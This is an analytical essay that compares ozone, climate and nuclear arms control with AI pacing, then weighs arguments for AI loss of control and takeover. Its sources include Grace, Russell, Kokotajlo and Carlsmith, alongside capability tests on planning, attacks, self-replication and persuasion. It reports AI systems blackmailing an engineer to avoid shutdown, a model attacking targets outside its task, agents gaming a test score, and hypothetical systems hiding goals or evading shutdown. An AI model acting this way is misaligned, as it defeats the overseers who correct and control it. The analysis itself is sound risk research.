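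New START expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal between the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. According to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*, Russia says it offered to keep the warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same, and got no answer. DeCamp (2026) reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* that the Kremlin was still complaining in late September that negotiations had not begun. France has announced that it will enlarge its nuclear arsenal and stop disclosing its size.

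Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November for the first talks between leaders on nuclear arms control since the treaty lapsed. They declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable. Putin said the declaration had no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply. Trump wants China in any new treaty. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* explains that China, which has a little over 600 warheads, wants the United States and Russia to make large cuts first.

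People have so far also met the larger goal of avoiding nuclear war, but it isn't clear that they did so reliably. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be false. If the outcome depended on who was on duty that night, then luck is part of the reason there has been no nuclear war for eighty years.

### The pace of AI development

Some of the people building advanced AI have said publicly that it is moving too fast. In July 2026 AI company employees called for a slower pace in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace of progress, and that countries cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first of these.

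Other chief executives disagreed about whether a slowdown was needed. ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* that Altman, who runs OpenAI, had promised to match the commitment on evaluators and that Musk had posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. By then, individual companies had paused some of their own work after incidents, but each decided for itself when to resume.

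The AI researcher Stuart Russell thinks these executives are in a prisoner's dilemma, as Gardels reports in *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*. Suppose two companies would both rather pause together than race. Each will still race whatever the other does, either to take the lead if the other pauses or to keep up if it races, so they don't get the joint pause they both prefer. Russell adds that investors would fire an executive who stopped alone.

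He also says that Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both want to stop, provided everyone else does. If they mean it, their situation is closer to what game theorists call an assurance game, or stag hunt, than to a prisoner's dilemma. Players in an assurance game will stop if the others do, and mainly need proof that the others have stopped, so inspections might be enough. A prisoner's dilemma also needs penalties, because each player would keep racing even after the others had stopped. Zuckerberg's answer suggests that some companies would need penalties.

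Only governments could impose limits on the pace of AI development, and the US government has declined to slow the industry down. Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and promised never to hold the technology back (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI*). On 29 September he and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Auditors could check whether a company follows its own procedures, but nobody has set a limit on the pace of development for them to verify.

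The United States and China have begun to talk about AI. After a summit in September, the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on advanced AI. In Shenzhen in November, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed AI guardrails were a good thing, The Korea Times reported. The two countries had still not agreed on a limit on AI or a way to verify one.

One AI chief executive told Russell that governments would not step in until a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and regarded that as the best case. Russell worries about missing an earlier point, when people have less time left before they lose control than they need to learn how to keep it. Most people he talks to think that point has passed. This is hearsay, but climate change shows how people could pass such a point before the outcome it makes unavoidable. The chance to limit warming to 1.5°C disappeared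 while warming was still at 1.4°C.

### Why ozone went better

The four problems differ in who has to change, what they would have to give up, and whether others can check.

| Case | Who has to change | Substitutes | Verification | Who gains by defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | At first, a few chemical producers | Affordable for most uses | Air samples and production reports | Sellers of banned gases, modestly |
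| Climate | Nearly every economy | Cheap for electricity, harder for steel and flying | Good for fossil fuels, weaker for land use | Countries that keep burning cheap fuel |
| Nuclear weapons | The US and Russia, and increasingly China | None that deters as well | Inspections until 2020, then mainly intelligence | A state that builds more in secret |
| AI development | A few companies, mostly in the US and China | None that offers the same lead | No agreed method | Whoever keeps going |

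A simple rule links these differences. A government or company that considers only its own interests will keep to an agreement when:

gain from cheating < chance of detection × cost of the response

Cheap substitutes reduce what a country gains by breaking or staying out of an international agreement, while verification and penalties increase what it can expect to lose. The Montreal Protocol changed both incentives by restricting trade in ozone-depleting gases with countries that stayed outside and by setting up a fund that paid for poorer members to switch to substitutes.

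Detection also worked. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising for several years, although countries reported making almost none. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply again. CFCs drift across borders, so inspectors can find evidence of production without permission to enter a factory. Warheads in a bunker leave no such trace, and a training run in a data centre leaves none that shows what the computers are doing.

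There are only four cases, and they differ in so many ways that nobody can say for certain which difference matters most. Having few actors is clearly not enough, because the United States and Russia needed only each other's consent to extend their limits and still let them lapse. Countries can measure one another's fossil-fuel emissions fairly well and still fall short, so verification is not enough by itself either.

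Comparisons within each case suggest that the gain from defecting matters a great deal. Climate efforts have gone best where substitutes became cheap, as in electricity. The ozone treaty has done worst with feedstocks, which it still lets companies produce. The Kigali Amendment also supports this pattern. It is estimated to avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming, more than the 0.2°C difference between current policies and all national pledges, although the two estimates use different baselines. The amendment covers a narrow group of chemicals, which makes them much easier to replace than coal or oil.

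AI development looks more like the arms race than like the ozone problem on most of these points. It does have few leading companies, and some of their heads say they want a limit. But a company that slowed down alone would lose revenue and perhaps its lead, and a government might fear losing military power. No safer product does the same job at the same speed. Unless that changes, an AI agreement would have to rely on verification and penalties.

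### How much control, and whose?

Haff's claim that people cannot control large technological systems is too strong if it covers goals like the Montreal Protocol's. A coalition of almost every state controlled a large outcome by removing a group of chemicals from most of the world economy, and it found and corrected at least one serious breach of the agreement.

People influence the climate but do not control it. They have lowered projected warming, probably by several tenths of a degree, but cannot reliably limit it to the level they chose. They controlled the number of nuclear weapons for as long as two governments wanted to, but the agreed limits are no longer in place. Those with the power to set a common goal for the pace of AI have not set one.

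A single country can have a large effect without being in control. Several governments can prevent an outcome the others want, but none can deliver it alone. The United States helped to raise the world's projected warming by leaving the Paris Agreement, but it could not bring warming down to 1.5°C by itself. China can hold up the three-way arms treaty that Trump wants, but it cannot make the other two countries disarm.

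Control at this level also has to outlast the people who establish it. If ozone over Antarctica recovers in 2066, governments will have kept to the Montreal Protocol for 79 years after signing it. By comparison, the New START nuclear arms treaty lasted 15 years.

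## Why would a more capable agent end up in control?

The governments and companies that negotiate over missiles and fossil fuels consist of people, and none of them is far more capable than all the others combined. AI systems might one day be. In AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, Katja Grace and two colleagues (2024) give five premises for thinking that humans would then lose control of their future. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the danger that humanity will die out or permanently lose its potential.)

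1. AI systems will become much better than humans at making decisions.
2. People will therefore hand most decisions to AI systems, wherever competence matters.
3. AI systems will often be able to make decisions that nobody gave them, because they will be good at manipulating situations.
4. If AI systems make most decisions, humans will lose control of the future.
5. If humans don't control the future, it will be bad by human standards.

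"Better" can mean wiser, faster or cheaper. A system with an ordinary manager's judgement might still replace managers if it answered in seconds and cost a few cents. The first three premises are predictions about AI, while premise 4 depends on what counts as control and premise 5 on how people would fare without control.

### From Butler's machines to Russell's gorillas

Butler described a version of this worry in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a New Zealand newspaper in 1863. He predicted that machines would succeed humans as the dominant beings on Earth and keep them much as humans keep horses and dogs. He expected the machines to be kind, because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. He also proposed destroying every machine immediately, and wrote that if people found this impossible, it would prove that their servitude had already begun. In his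 account, machines gain control because people make themselves dependent on them, so the machines don't need to want power.

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio programme, Turing (1951) thought that machines would soon overtake human thinking. He concluded, as quoted in *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022): "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control." In another remark from 1951, quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), Turing imagined people keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but he thought humans would feel greatly humbled even if this worked.

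I. J. Good gave a reason to expect a large gap in ability between machines and people. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent* (Connolly, Althaus and Skipper) quotes him as saying that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good still favored building one, and his *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) opens by claiming that human survival depended on doing so soon.

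Intelligence gives humans power over the world and over other species, so Russell asks how they could keep power forever over machines more intelligent than themselves. He compares humanity's possible position with that of gorillas. The ancestors of humans and gorillas diverged about ten million years ago, as You On AI Field Guide's *Stuart Russell* recounts, and the gorillas' future now depends on what humans choose to do. People can endanger gorillas without hating them, just by wanting the land for something else.

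Russell's view of premise 1 has shifted. In 2022 he called language models' understanding "brittle" and thought general-purpose AI still needed conceptual breakthroughs. More recently, according to NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*, he claimed that AI systems were already better mathematicians than all the mathematics professors. That claim is probably too strong, since professors also choose which problems are worth solving. He has warned against imagining a single moment when AI overtakes humans, because a system can be far ahead in one kind of thinking and far behind in another.

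### Three routes from capability to control

The premises run together several ways in which an agent could gain control, and each makes different assumptions about what the agent wants.

People may delegate decisions to AI because it makes better ones. Even a perfectly obedient system with no interest in power could end up making most of a company's decisions, as long as its results were good enough for people to keep delegating to it. Its goals matter more once people can no longer check its work. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, whom AI Impacts quotes, imagines an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. He can hold interviews and ask for references, but a dishonest candidate can do well at both, so he may lose the company to someone he freely chose.

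Competition can push people to delegate decisions to AI when they would rather not. A general who insists on approving every order may lose to one who lets software react at once. Here too, the AI needs no goals of its own. It is enough that quicker or cheaper decisions win and that people care more about winning than about making the decisions themselves. Russell told NDTV that an office worker might teach an AI system to do his job and then be dismissed, and that the same could happen at every level until AI ran the organisation. Economic pressure could take this process a long way without any system breaking a rule.

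An AI system could also take over decisions that nobody gave it. Only this route requires the system to have a troublesome goal, meaning one that lasts beyond a single task, conflicts with what people want, and is easier to achieve with more control. The last condition is easy to meet, because a system is more likely to finish almost any long project if nobody can interrupt it. Russell defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do, and expects a capable machine to take steps in advance to protect its objective.

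The routes can combine. Richard Ngo, another researcher whom AI Impacts quotes, suggests that AI systems might deceive people into deploying them widely as assistants, then manipulate their users and accept more and more responsibility until they effectively controlled large companies. People hand over most of the decisions in this scenario, but the systems intend from the start to keep them.

### Did intelligence give humans their power?

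The fate of gorillas shows that one species can end up at another's mercy. It is weaker evidence that individual intelligence was the cause.

In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died of malnutrition at Cooper Creek in Australia, where Aboriginal people had lived for thousands of years. The explorers were no less intelligent than the locals, but they lacked knowledge built up there over generations, such as how to prepare a fern called nardoo so that it was safe to live on. Human power over gorillas has also grown enormously in the past few thousand years, much too quickly for a change in individual intelligence to explain. People gained that power by accumulating knowledge and working together in large numbers.

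Intelligence still mattered, since gorillas had just as long to build up a culture and never produced guns or logging companies. It seems to have been a prerequisite. Humans needed enough of it to learn from one another and cooperate, and much of their power came from the accumulated results.

If human power comes from culture and cooperation, an AI system with no money, equipment or helpers might have little power however well it reasoned. But AI systems would not have to build a culture from nothing. Russell expects every general-purpose system to have access to all of humanity's knowledge and skills, and developers can pass what one copy learns to the rest. AI systems could therefore acquire culture and cooperation far faster than humans did.

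Humans would keep their own culture too, and could use AI to defend themselves. Gorillas never had human tools, and they didn't design humans, choose their training or test them before release. Russell replies that people may not understand what they need to defend against. He said in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy* that chimpanzees cannot imagine how humans might wipe them out because they have no idea of nuclear weapons. His reply applies when the gap in ability is very large. If the gap is small, people could probably understand the threat and use other AI systems against it.

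### What small conquering forces show

History offers some evidence about smaller gaps. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, looks at three invasions in which a few Europeans defeated much larger powers:

- Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, and he took its capital, Tenochtitlan, two years later.
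- Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He came to meet the emperor with promises of peace and took him hostage.
- Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513.

Kokotajlo does not think better weapons alone explain these victories. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and gone home. It is also unlikely that one corner of Europe happened to produce so many brilliant commanders at once. He credits experience, since the Portuguese had spent more than a century seizing ports along the African coast, and Pizarro could copy Cortés.

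Kokotajlo concludes that an AI system could take over without miraculous technology, and without starting out stronger than the rest of the world combined. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he describes conquest as a process of persuading people to obey, in which each victory brings new allies who help to win the next.

Those allies change what we can conclude from the conquest. For the final assault on Tenochtitlan, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, so the Spaniards were roughly 1% of the army. A reader of the talk, citing the historian Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, points out that local peoples were hostile to one another and sought allies of their own. The Tlaxcalans, who joined Cortés, could reasonably have seen the war as their own campaign against the Aztecs, with help from foreigners.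 The best-known accounts come from the Spaniards, who had reasons to flatter themselves. Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire* that they presented the conquest as a just war and belittled the people they fought.

Disease also helped Cortés and Pizarro. Smallpox spread through Mexico before Cortés's final assault, and Pizarro arrived during a plague and a civil war. Kokotajlo answers that smallpox killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies, and that no epidemic helped Afonso. But Afonso had better ships and more support from home, and he wanted only ports, so the one case without disease is also the least like taking over a whole society.

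Three famous successes cannot show how often such attempts succeed. Asked about failures, Kokotajlo guessed that perhaps half a dozen to a dozen other expeditions had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Japan faced much better-armed Western powers in the 1850s and kept its independence while it modernised. The side with better weapons may not win if the weaker side stays united and has time to learn.

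These invasions are good evidence that a small outside force can win when its opponents are divided and some of them expect to gain by helping it. They give little support to the idea that intelligence brings power, because the conquistadors were no more intelligent than the people they defeated. Kokotajlo has to suppose that greater intelligence could give an AI system the kind of advantage that experience gave the conquistadors. The role of the helpers may be the more useful lesson. He suggests that a takeover could set some humans with AI advisers against other humans and leave the advisers in charge, without humans having to fight robots.

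### Don't people decide what AI does?

The Internet Governance Project, a group that studies internet policy, rejects this whole argument. It says people decide which tasks AI performs, and machines value only what people tell them to value. It adds that machines have an off switch and depend on humans for energy, materials and code. A machine could act against its instructions, it argues, only if it were alive, meaning able to preserve and reproduce itself without human help.

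Russell accepts part of this. He is concerned with harmful objectives "that we ourselves have inserted", so a machine doesn't have to become conscious or invent a purpose to cause harm. People are bad at describing what they want, which he illustrates with stories about genies, where the third wish is always to undo the first two.

Russell now thinks that systems may also acquire aims nobody chose. Since about 2020, developers have trained AI on vast amounts of writing by people who wanted to stay alive, get rich and gain power. In Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*, he describes tests in which systems blackmailed an engineer to avoid being switched off. These tests count against the claim that AI can only value what people tell it to. But the situations were artificial, and the tests don't establish Russell's claim that these systems have a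 very strong instinct for self-preservation.

Russell complains that people talk about the off switch as though a superintelligent machine would be too stupid to think of it. The point about machines' dependence on people is harder to dismiss. As Butler saw, a machine that needs people to run its power stations has a reason to keep them alive and working. Until AI systems can maintain themselves, this dependence limits what they could gain by taking control.

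This objection weakens premise 3 but barely affects premise 2, because deciding which tasks AI performs is what people do when they delegate. The Internet Governance Project also accepts that no individual directly controls a market, so competition could still lead to AI making decisions even if each person chose what their own systems did.

### Would AI systems want the same things?

Talk of "AI taking control" can suggest a single rival with a single will. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that many treated AI as a competitor to humans or made the danger depend on machines becoming conscious. They found much less about infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. Their criticism of how people argue is fair, but it doesn't show that AI systems lack goals. The papers also come from a September 2024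 search, so they predate the more independent systems of 2025 and 2026.

A company might run thousands of copies of a model, each with different instructions. The copies might have no common aim, in which case they could not plan a takeover together. Good (1962) thought that if machines communicated closely enough, whether they were one machine or several would be a matter of definition. He wanted the world to have only one eventually, under United Nations control, because he feared that several would come into conflict.

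Conflict among AI systems would not necessarily save the people caught up in it. The conquistadors were badly divided. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him, and Pizarro's men later fought one another, yet the Spaniards ended up ruling both the Aztec and Inca empires. People could side with some AI systems against others, but that might not protect them either. The Tlaxcalans sided with the Spaniards against the Aztecs, and the Spaniards later broke their treaties with them.

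If AI systems have no unified aims, premise 3 becomes less likely, at least for a coordinated takeover. Delegation and competition don't require the systems to share aims, or even to have lasting ones.

### Does making most decisions amount to control?

AI Impacts notes, against its own case, that people already own software that is far better than they are at particular tasks, and it has not disempowered them. A phone network makes millions of decisions a second about where to send data, and callers don't feel ruled by it. Premise 4 is therefore false as a general rule. Whether people lose control depends on which decisions a system makes and whether people could take them back, as with the city's chlorine dose.

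But people still choose what the phone network is for, and they notice when calls fail. Both would be harder with systems that also chose the goals and judged the results, especially if those systems were better at explaining away failures than people were at detecting them. The late Roman emperor who signs whatever his officials put in front of him has a legal right to refuse, but that right is of little use if he cannot tell a good order from a bad one. Premise 4 becomes more plausible as people delegate setting goals and checking work as well as narrow tasks.

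### Could the weaker side simply trade?

A different objection is that even though AI systems may become much more powerful than humans, this would not be bad for humans. Every individual is already far weaker than the rest of society, yet most people don't live in fear of it, because the law protects them and others gain by dealing with them. Retired people live on savings and investments without working. The European aristocracy lost much of its relative power during the industrial revolution, but many of its members continued to live comfortably. Humans might also live comfortably among AI systems that obeyed the law.

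Trade can help both sides even when one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can produce either 100 loaves of bread or 1,000 reports, while a person can produce one loaf or two reports. The AI system gives up ten reports for each loaf it bakes. If the person bakes a loaf and swaps it for five reports, the person gets three more reports than they could have written in that time, and the AI system gives up five fewer than if it had baked the loaf itself.

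The example also shows how little this might protect people. The AI system could bake that loaf itself in 36 seconds, so it would never pay more for an hour of human work than 36 seconds of its own time are worth. If the land and energy that keep a person alive for an hour could run the AI system for more than 36 seconds, their owner would earn more by using them to run the AI system. People would then have to live off their property instead of wages, and they would depend on the law to protect that property.

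The main disagreement is over whether the law would continue to protect humans. AI systems might want secure property rights among themselves, and seizing human property could undermine those rights. But legal systems have often protected some groups while excluding others, as slave-owning societies did. The Spanish conquest offers evidence for both views. The Tlaxcalans lost the independence their treaties had promised, but for a time the Spaniards treated them better than neighbouring peoples, partly because the Spaniards still needed local people to govern and collect tribute.

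The trade objection is the best case against premise 5, because people who were only relatively disempowered could still live well. It doesn't weaken the first four premises. Humans whose comfort depended on laws that AI systems enforced would have no independent way to stop those systems from changing the laws.

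## What would AI systems need in order to seize control?

In a takeover, AI systems would make decisions that nobody had handed to them, and would keep making them while people tried to stop it. This requires far more of the systems than waiting for people to delegate. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that exceptional performance on a mental task does not show that a system could cause a catastrophe. They say it would also need autonomy, access, persistence and strategic competence, and human safeguards would have to be weak. Carlsmith (2021) argues for worry in detail in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, and he too sees a large gap between seeking power and getting it.

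A successful takeover would seem to need five things:

- *Goals that conflict with what people want.* A system without a lasting goal of this kind has no reason to take anything from anyone.
- *Long-range planning.* A takeover would involve many steps, and people would react to them. A system that could not foresee their reactions would give itself away early.
- *Access to money, computers and infrastructure.* A system can make plans with only a computer to run on. To carry them out, it needs things that people own and guard.
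- *The ability to survive a shutdown attempt.* Otherwise the first people to notice the takeover could end it.
- *An advantage that governments acting together could not overcome.* A system that escaped shutdown but lost every later confrontation would be more like a fugitive than a ruler.

Meeting one condition can make another harder to meet. Carlsmith points out that developing new technology can take laboratories, workers and factories, which people would notice. A system that stayed hidden would have to manage without most of these. It might instead gain power openly, for example by selling services people wanted. Automation would also help it, because a factory full of robots can keep running under new control, while one that needs human workers stops if they walk out.

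Good planning would also make bad goals harder to spot. Carlsmith suggests that once a system understands why power is useful, it may soon understand the risk of getting caught. People might then see only a brief period of clumsy attempts to gain power, or none at all. A system could behave well for years after its release because seizing power was not yet worth the risk. It might try later if, say, damage done by other AI systems improved its chances.

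### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom uses the term *decisive strategic advantage* for an advantage that nobody else could overcome. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* defines it as enough superiority for an agent to achieve complete world domination.

Whether an agent has this advantage depends on its opponents. A technology that would have let someone rule the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Carlsmith expects that by the time very capable AI systems exist, people will have better ways to detect and contain them, some of which will use AI. A system that could have beaten the defences of 2021 might therefore fail against the defences in place when it is built.

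Dominating the world may also be much harder than destroying it, since a ruler has to win the first fight and then stay safe from later attacks. An AI system without a decisive advantage could therefore still be extremely dangerous. For example, it might be able to start a war that killed most people and destroyed the system too.

An agent with a decisive advantage might also choose not to use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it didn't try to rule the world. But it had only a handful of bombs in 1946, so it may never have had a decisive advantage. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom argues that many of the things that hold humans back from using such an advantage would not apply to an AI system. For example, most people would refuse to bet everything they own on a coin toss that might double it, but an AI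 system that valued its second billion dollars as much as its first would not share that reluctance.

Pimpale observes in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that much thinking about AI policy assumes an actor with sufficiently better AI could disempower everyone else. This is true by definition if "sufficiently" means "enough to win", so the useful question is what the advantage would consist of. Pimpale proposes to examine how plausible various concrete ways of gaining one are.

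### Many copies in place of one superior system

AI systems could take control without any one of them ruling the others. They could compete with one another, as the quarrelling conquistadors did, and still leave people powerless. Carlsmith would consider humanity's position tenuous if nearly all the most capable systems sought power in unintended ways and drove most scientific and economic growth.

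Enough copies of an AI system could make up for a lack of individual brilliance. If each copy were as capable as a skilled engineer and ran at ten times human speed, 100,000 copies would do the work of a million engineers. Carlsmith adds that copies might coordinate much better than human groups, and that even systems with different goals might cooperate against humans.

This substitution has limits. Every copy needs computing power, which is expensive and which other users want too. Even a million copies working as engineers can't make a month-long experiment finish in a second. Copies of the same system also share its weaknesses, so a defence that stops one may stop them all. They would face organisations as well as individuals. A system can be better than the best human worker and still lose to a government or large company with good technology, including AI systems that do what the organisation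 wants.

The copies would also need a common purpose. About 700 OpenAI agents worked together to attack the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, but METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, thinks they were mainly trying to find out how a test was scored. Holding power would require cooperating for years, which is much harder than cooperating on a task for a few days.

### The state of vulnerability

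Stix and colleagues describe society as being in a *state of vulnerability* when an AI system has enough capability, resources and permission to cause a loss of control, or could get them by itself. They call the event that then triggers the loss a *catalyst*.

People could make themselves vulnerable to an AI takeover by giving a powerful system an important job and broad access because they misjudged it or feared falling behind a competitor. An AI system could also create this vulnerability by getting around its restrictions and acquiring resources nobody meant it to have.

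Stix and colleagues argue that three features of a system's surroundings matter alongside its capability:

- *Deployment context* is what the system does and where. A model that transcribes old documents for an army poses much less risk than the same model helping to choose targets.
- *Affordances* are the means it has of affecting the world, such as an internet connection or the ability to run code. A model may be able to write a convincing email, but it can't send one without access to an email account.
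- *Permissions* are what its operators authorise it to do with those means. A system might have access to a social media site and permission to read posts but not to publish them.

These features determine how much of its capability a system can use. A highly capable model that can only answer questions may pose less danger than a weaker one that runs a power grid. People can also change these features now. Nobody knows what level of capability would make a loss of control possible, but a company can list what its systems are allowed to do and remove any permissions their work doesn't require. Stix and colleagues recommend this, and would refuse some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits or safeguards.

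They don't expect such limits to hold indefinitely. An AI system with fewer permissions is usually less useful, so companies and governments will be tempted to grant more. More capable systems might also persuade people to loosen the restrictions, or find ways around them.

The catalyst can be *misalignment*, in which a system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend, or what Stix and colleagues call a *pure malfunction*. In their example, older language models explained the word "distribute" when users asked what a certain rare string of letters meant. Even if researchers solved misalignment, some malfunctions would remain, and nobody can find them all in advance.

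A malfunction alone could cause a disaster, such as a long blackout, but it is a much less plausible cause of a takeover. To seize power, a system would have to keep pursuing it against opposition, and random errors are unlikely to produce a plan. The more plausible causes are misalignment or a person deliberately directing the system to seize power.

Stix and colleagues conclude that once society is vulnerable, most paths eventually lead to a loss of control, and they call every deployment "a roll of the dice". Whether they are right depends on how fast the risk falls. If each deployment carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in a thousand deployments would be about 63%. If people learned enough from each deployment to halve the risk of the next, the total chance would stay below 0.2% however many deployments followed. Stix and colleagues do not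 estimate these chances. They argue that people should act as though a system will fail because nobody can prove that it never will. That is a sensible rule for planning, but it doesn't show that a loss of control is likely.

Sienicki and Sienicki express a related idea as a gap between the capabilities of AI systems and people's capacity to control them:

gap = AI capability − capacity for control

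They acknowledge that nobody has a common unit for measuring an AI system's abilities and the safeguards against it. They also note that a growing gap between the two isn't necessarily dangerous if the safeguards are still more than adequate, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe. The formula is a reminder to consider both, since a test of an AI system's abilities doesn't measure the safeguards.

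### How far have AI systems got?

No test covers a whole takeover, but researchers have measured several of the abilities that one would require.

**Planning.** METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers measurements beyond 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the true figure could be much higher.

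A 50% success rate is also low for a plan with many steps. A plan that required twenty such tasks in a row, without retries, would work about once in a million tries. This estimate exaggerates the difficulty because real systems can check their work and try again, but opponents would add difficulties that METR's tasks don't include. AI systems therefore partly meet the planning condition.

**Attacking networks.** The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a simulated attack through software that its targets relied on, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. AISI ran the test with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, and OpenAI says the public version of Astra refuses advanced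 cyber requests. The result is strong evidence of Astra's ability, but doesn't show how often such attacks would succeed against real organisations.

**Conflicting goals.** Nobody had asked Astra for those attacks, and the targets were outside the limits of its task. The test is also evidence that a system can do serious things its users don't want. But a system can overstep the limits of a task without having a goal that lasts from one task to the next, let alone wanting to rule. This condition is at most partly met, and it is the hardest to judge because a system with such a goal might have reason to hide it.

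**Surviving shutdown.** A system that could copy itself to other computers and keep the copies running would be harder to switch off. AISI's RepliBench (2025) breaks this ability into smaller tasks. Given ten attempts, the best model tested had a better-than-even chance of success on 15 of 20 groups of tasks. Models did worst at passing identity checks and keeping copies running for long periods. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), AISI reported success rates above 60% for the two best models, but thought a real-world attempt by a model to copy itself was unlikely to succeed.

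These results predate the leading models of late 2026, which would probably do better. But a system would need every component to work in the same attempt, not just most of them in separate tests, and people would also be hunting for the copies. On this evidence, the condition has not been met, although many of its components are in place.

**Persuasion.** An AI system that can't act physically could persuade people to act for it. Hackenburg and colleagues found in a preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. But persuading someone to donate is very different from persuading them to betray their employer or ignore an alarm. Someone asked to do either might also consult a colleague or another AI system.

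**Access.** People have already given AI systems considerable access without being manipulated into it. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May. Stix and colleagues count AI research as a high-stakes setting, along with the military and critical infrastructure. AI systems therefore have some of the computer access they would need. They lack the necessary control of physical infrastructure, because people still run most power stations and chip factories and can refuse to cooperate.

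**A decisive advantage.** No evidence suggests that any AI system, or group of systems, could defeat governments acting together. Laboratory tests could not settle the question, because the result would depend on how quickly people noticed the danger and whether they cooperated. The condition is unmet, but governments have struggled to cooperate on climate change and nuclear weapons, which suggests that an AI system might never have to face them all at once.

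### Carlsmith's chain of probabilities

Carlsmith tried to estimate how likely all of this is by 2070. He divided the argument into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming that all the earlier ones had happened. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the probability of the whole chain:

65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% ≈ 5%

The last column below shows what the final result would be if one step were certain and the others stayed the same.

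| Step | Carlsmith's probability | Running product | Result if this step were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build and afford AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand what power would let them do | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 6.4% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 12.8% |
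| Some systems in use seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 7.9% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

Two of the 40% estimates could raise the result the most. One concerns how hard it is to build systems that don't seek power. Carlsmith thinks ordinary testing would reveal many problems before release, and that companies would have reasons not to use a system they distrusted, but competition might lead some of them to use it anyway. The other concerns whether a failure costing a trillion dollars, about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, would grow into a takeover. Losing that much money is very different from losing power permanently, and people might respond with new laws or a ban on certain systems.

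The final step matters less here because it concerns how bad a takeover would be. Without it, Carlsmith's estimate of the chance of permanent disempowerment by this route is 5.4%.

Small disagreements about the estimates can change the total a lot. Doubling either 40% estimate doubles the total to about 10%, and halving either one reduces the total to 2.6%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values throughout, he got totals from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

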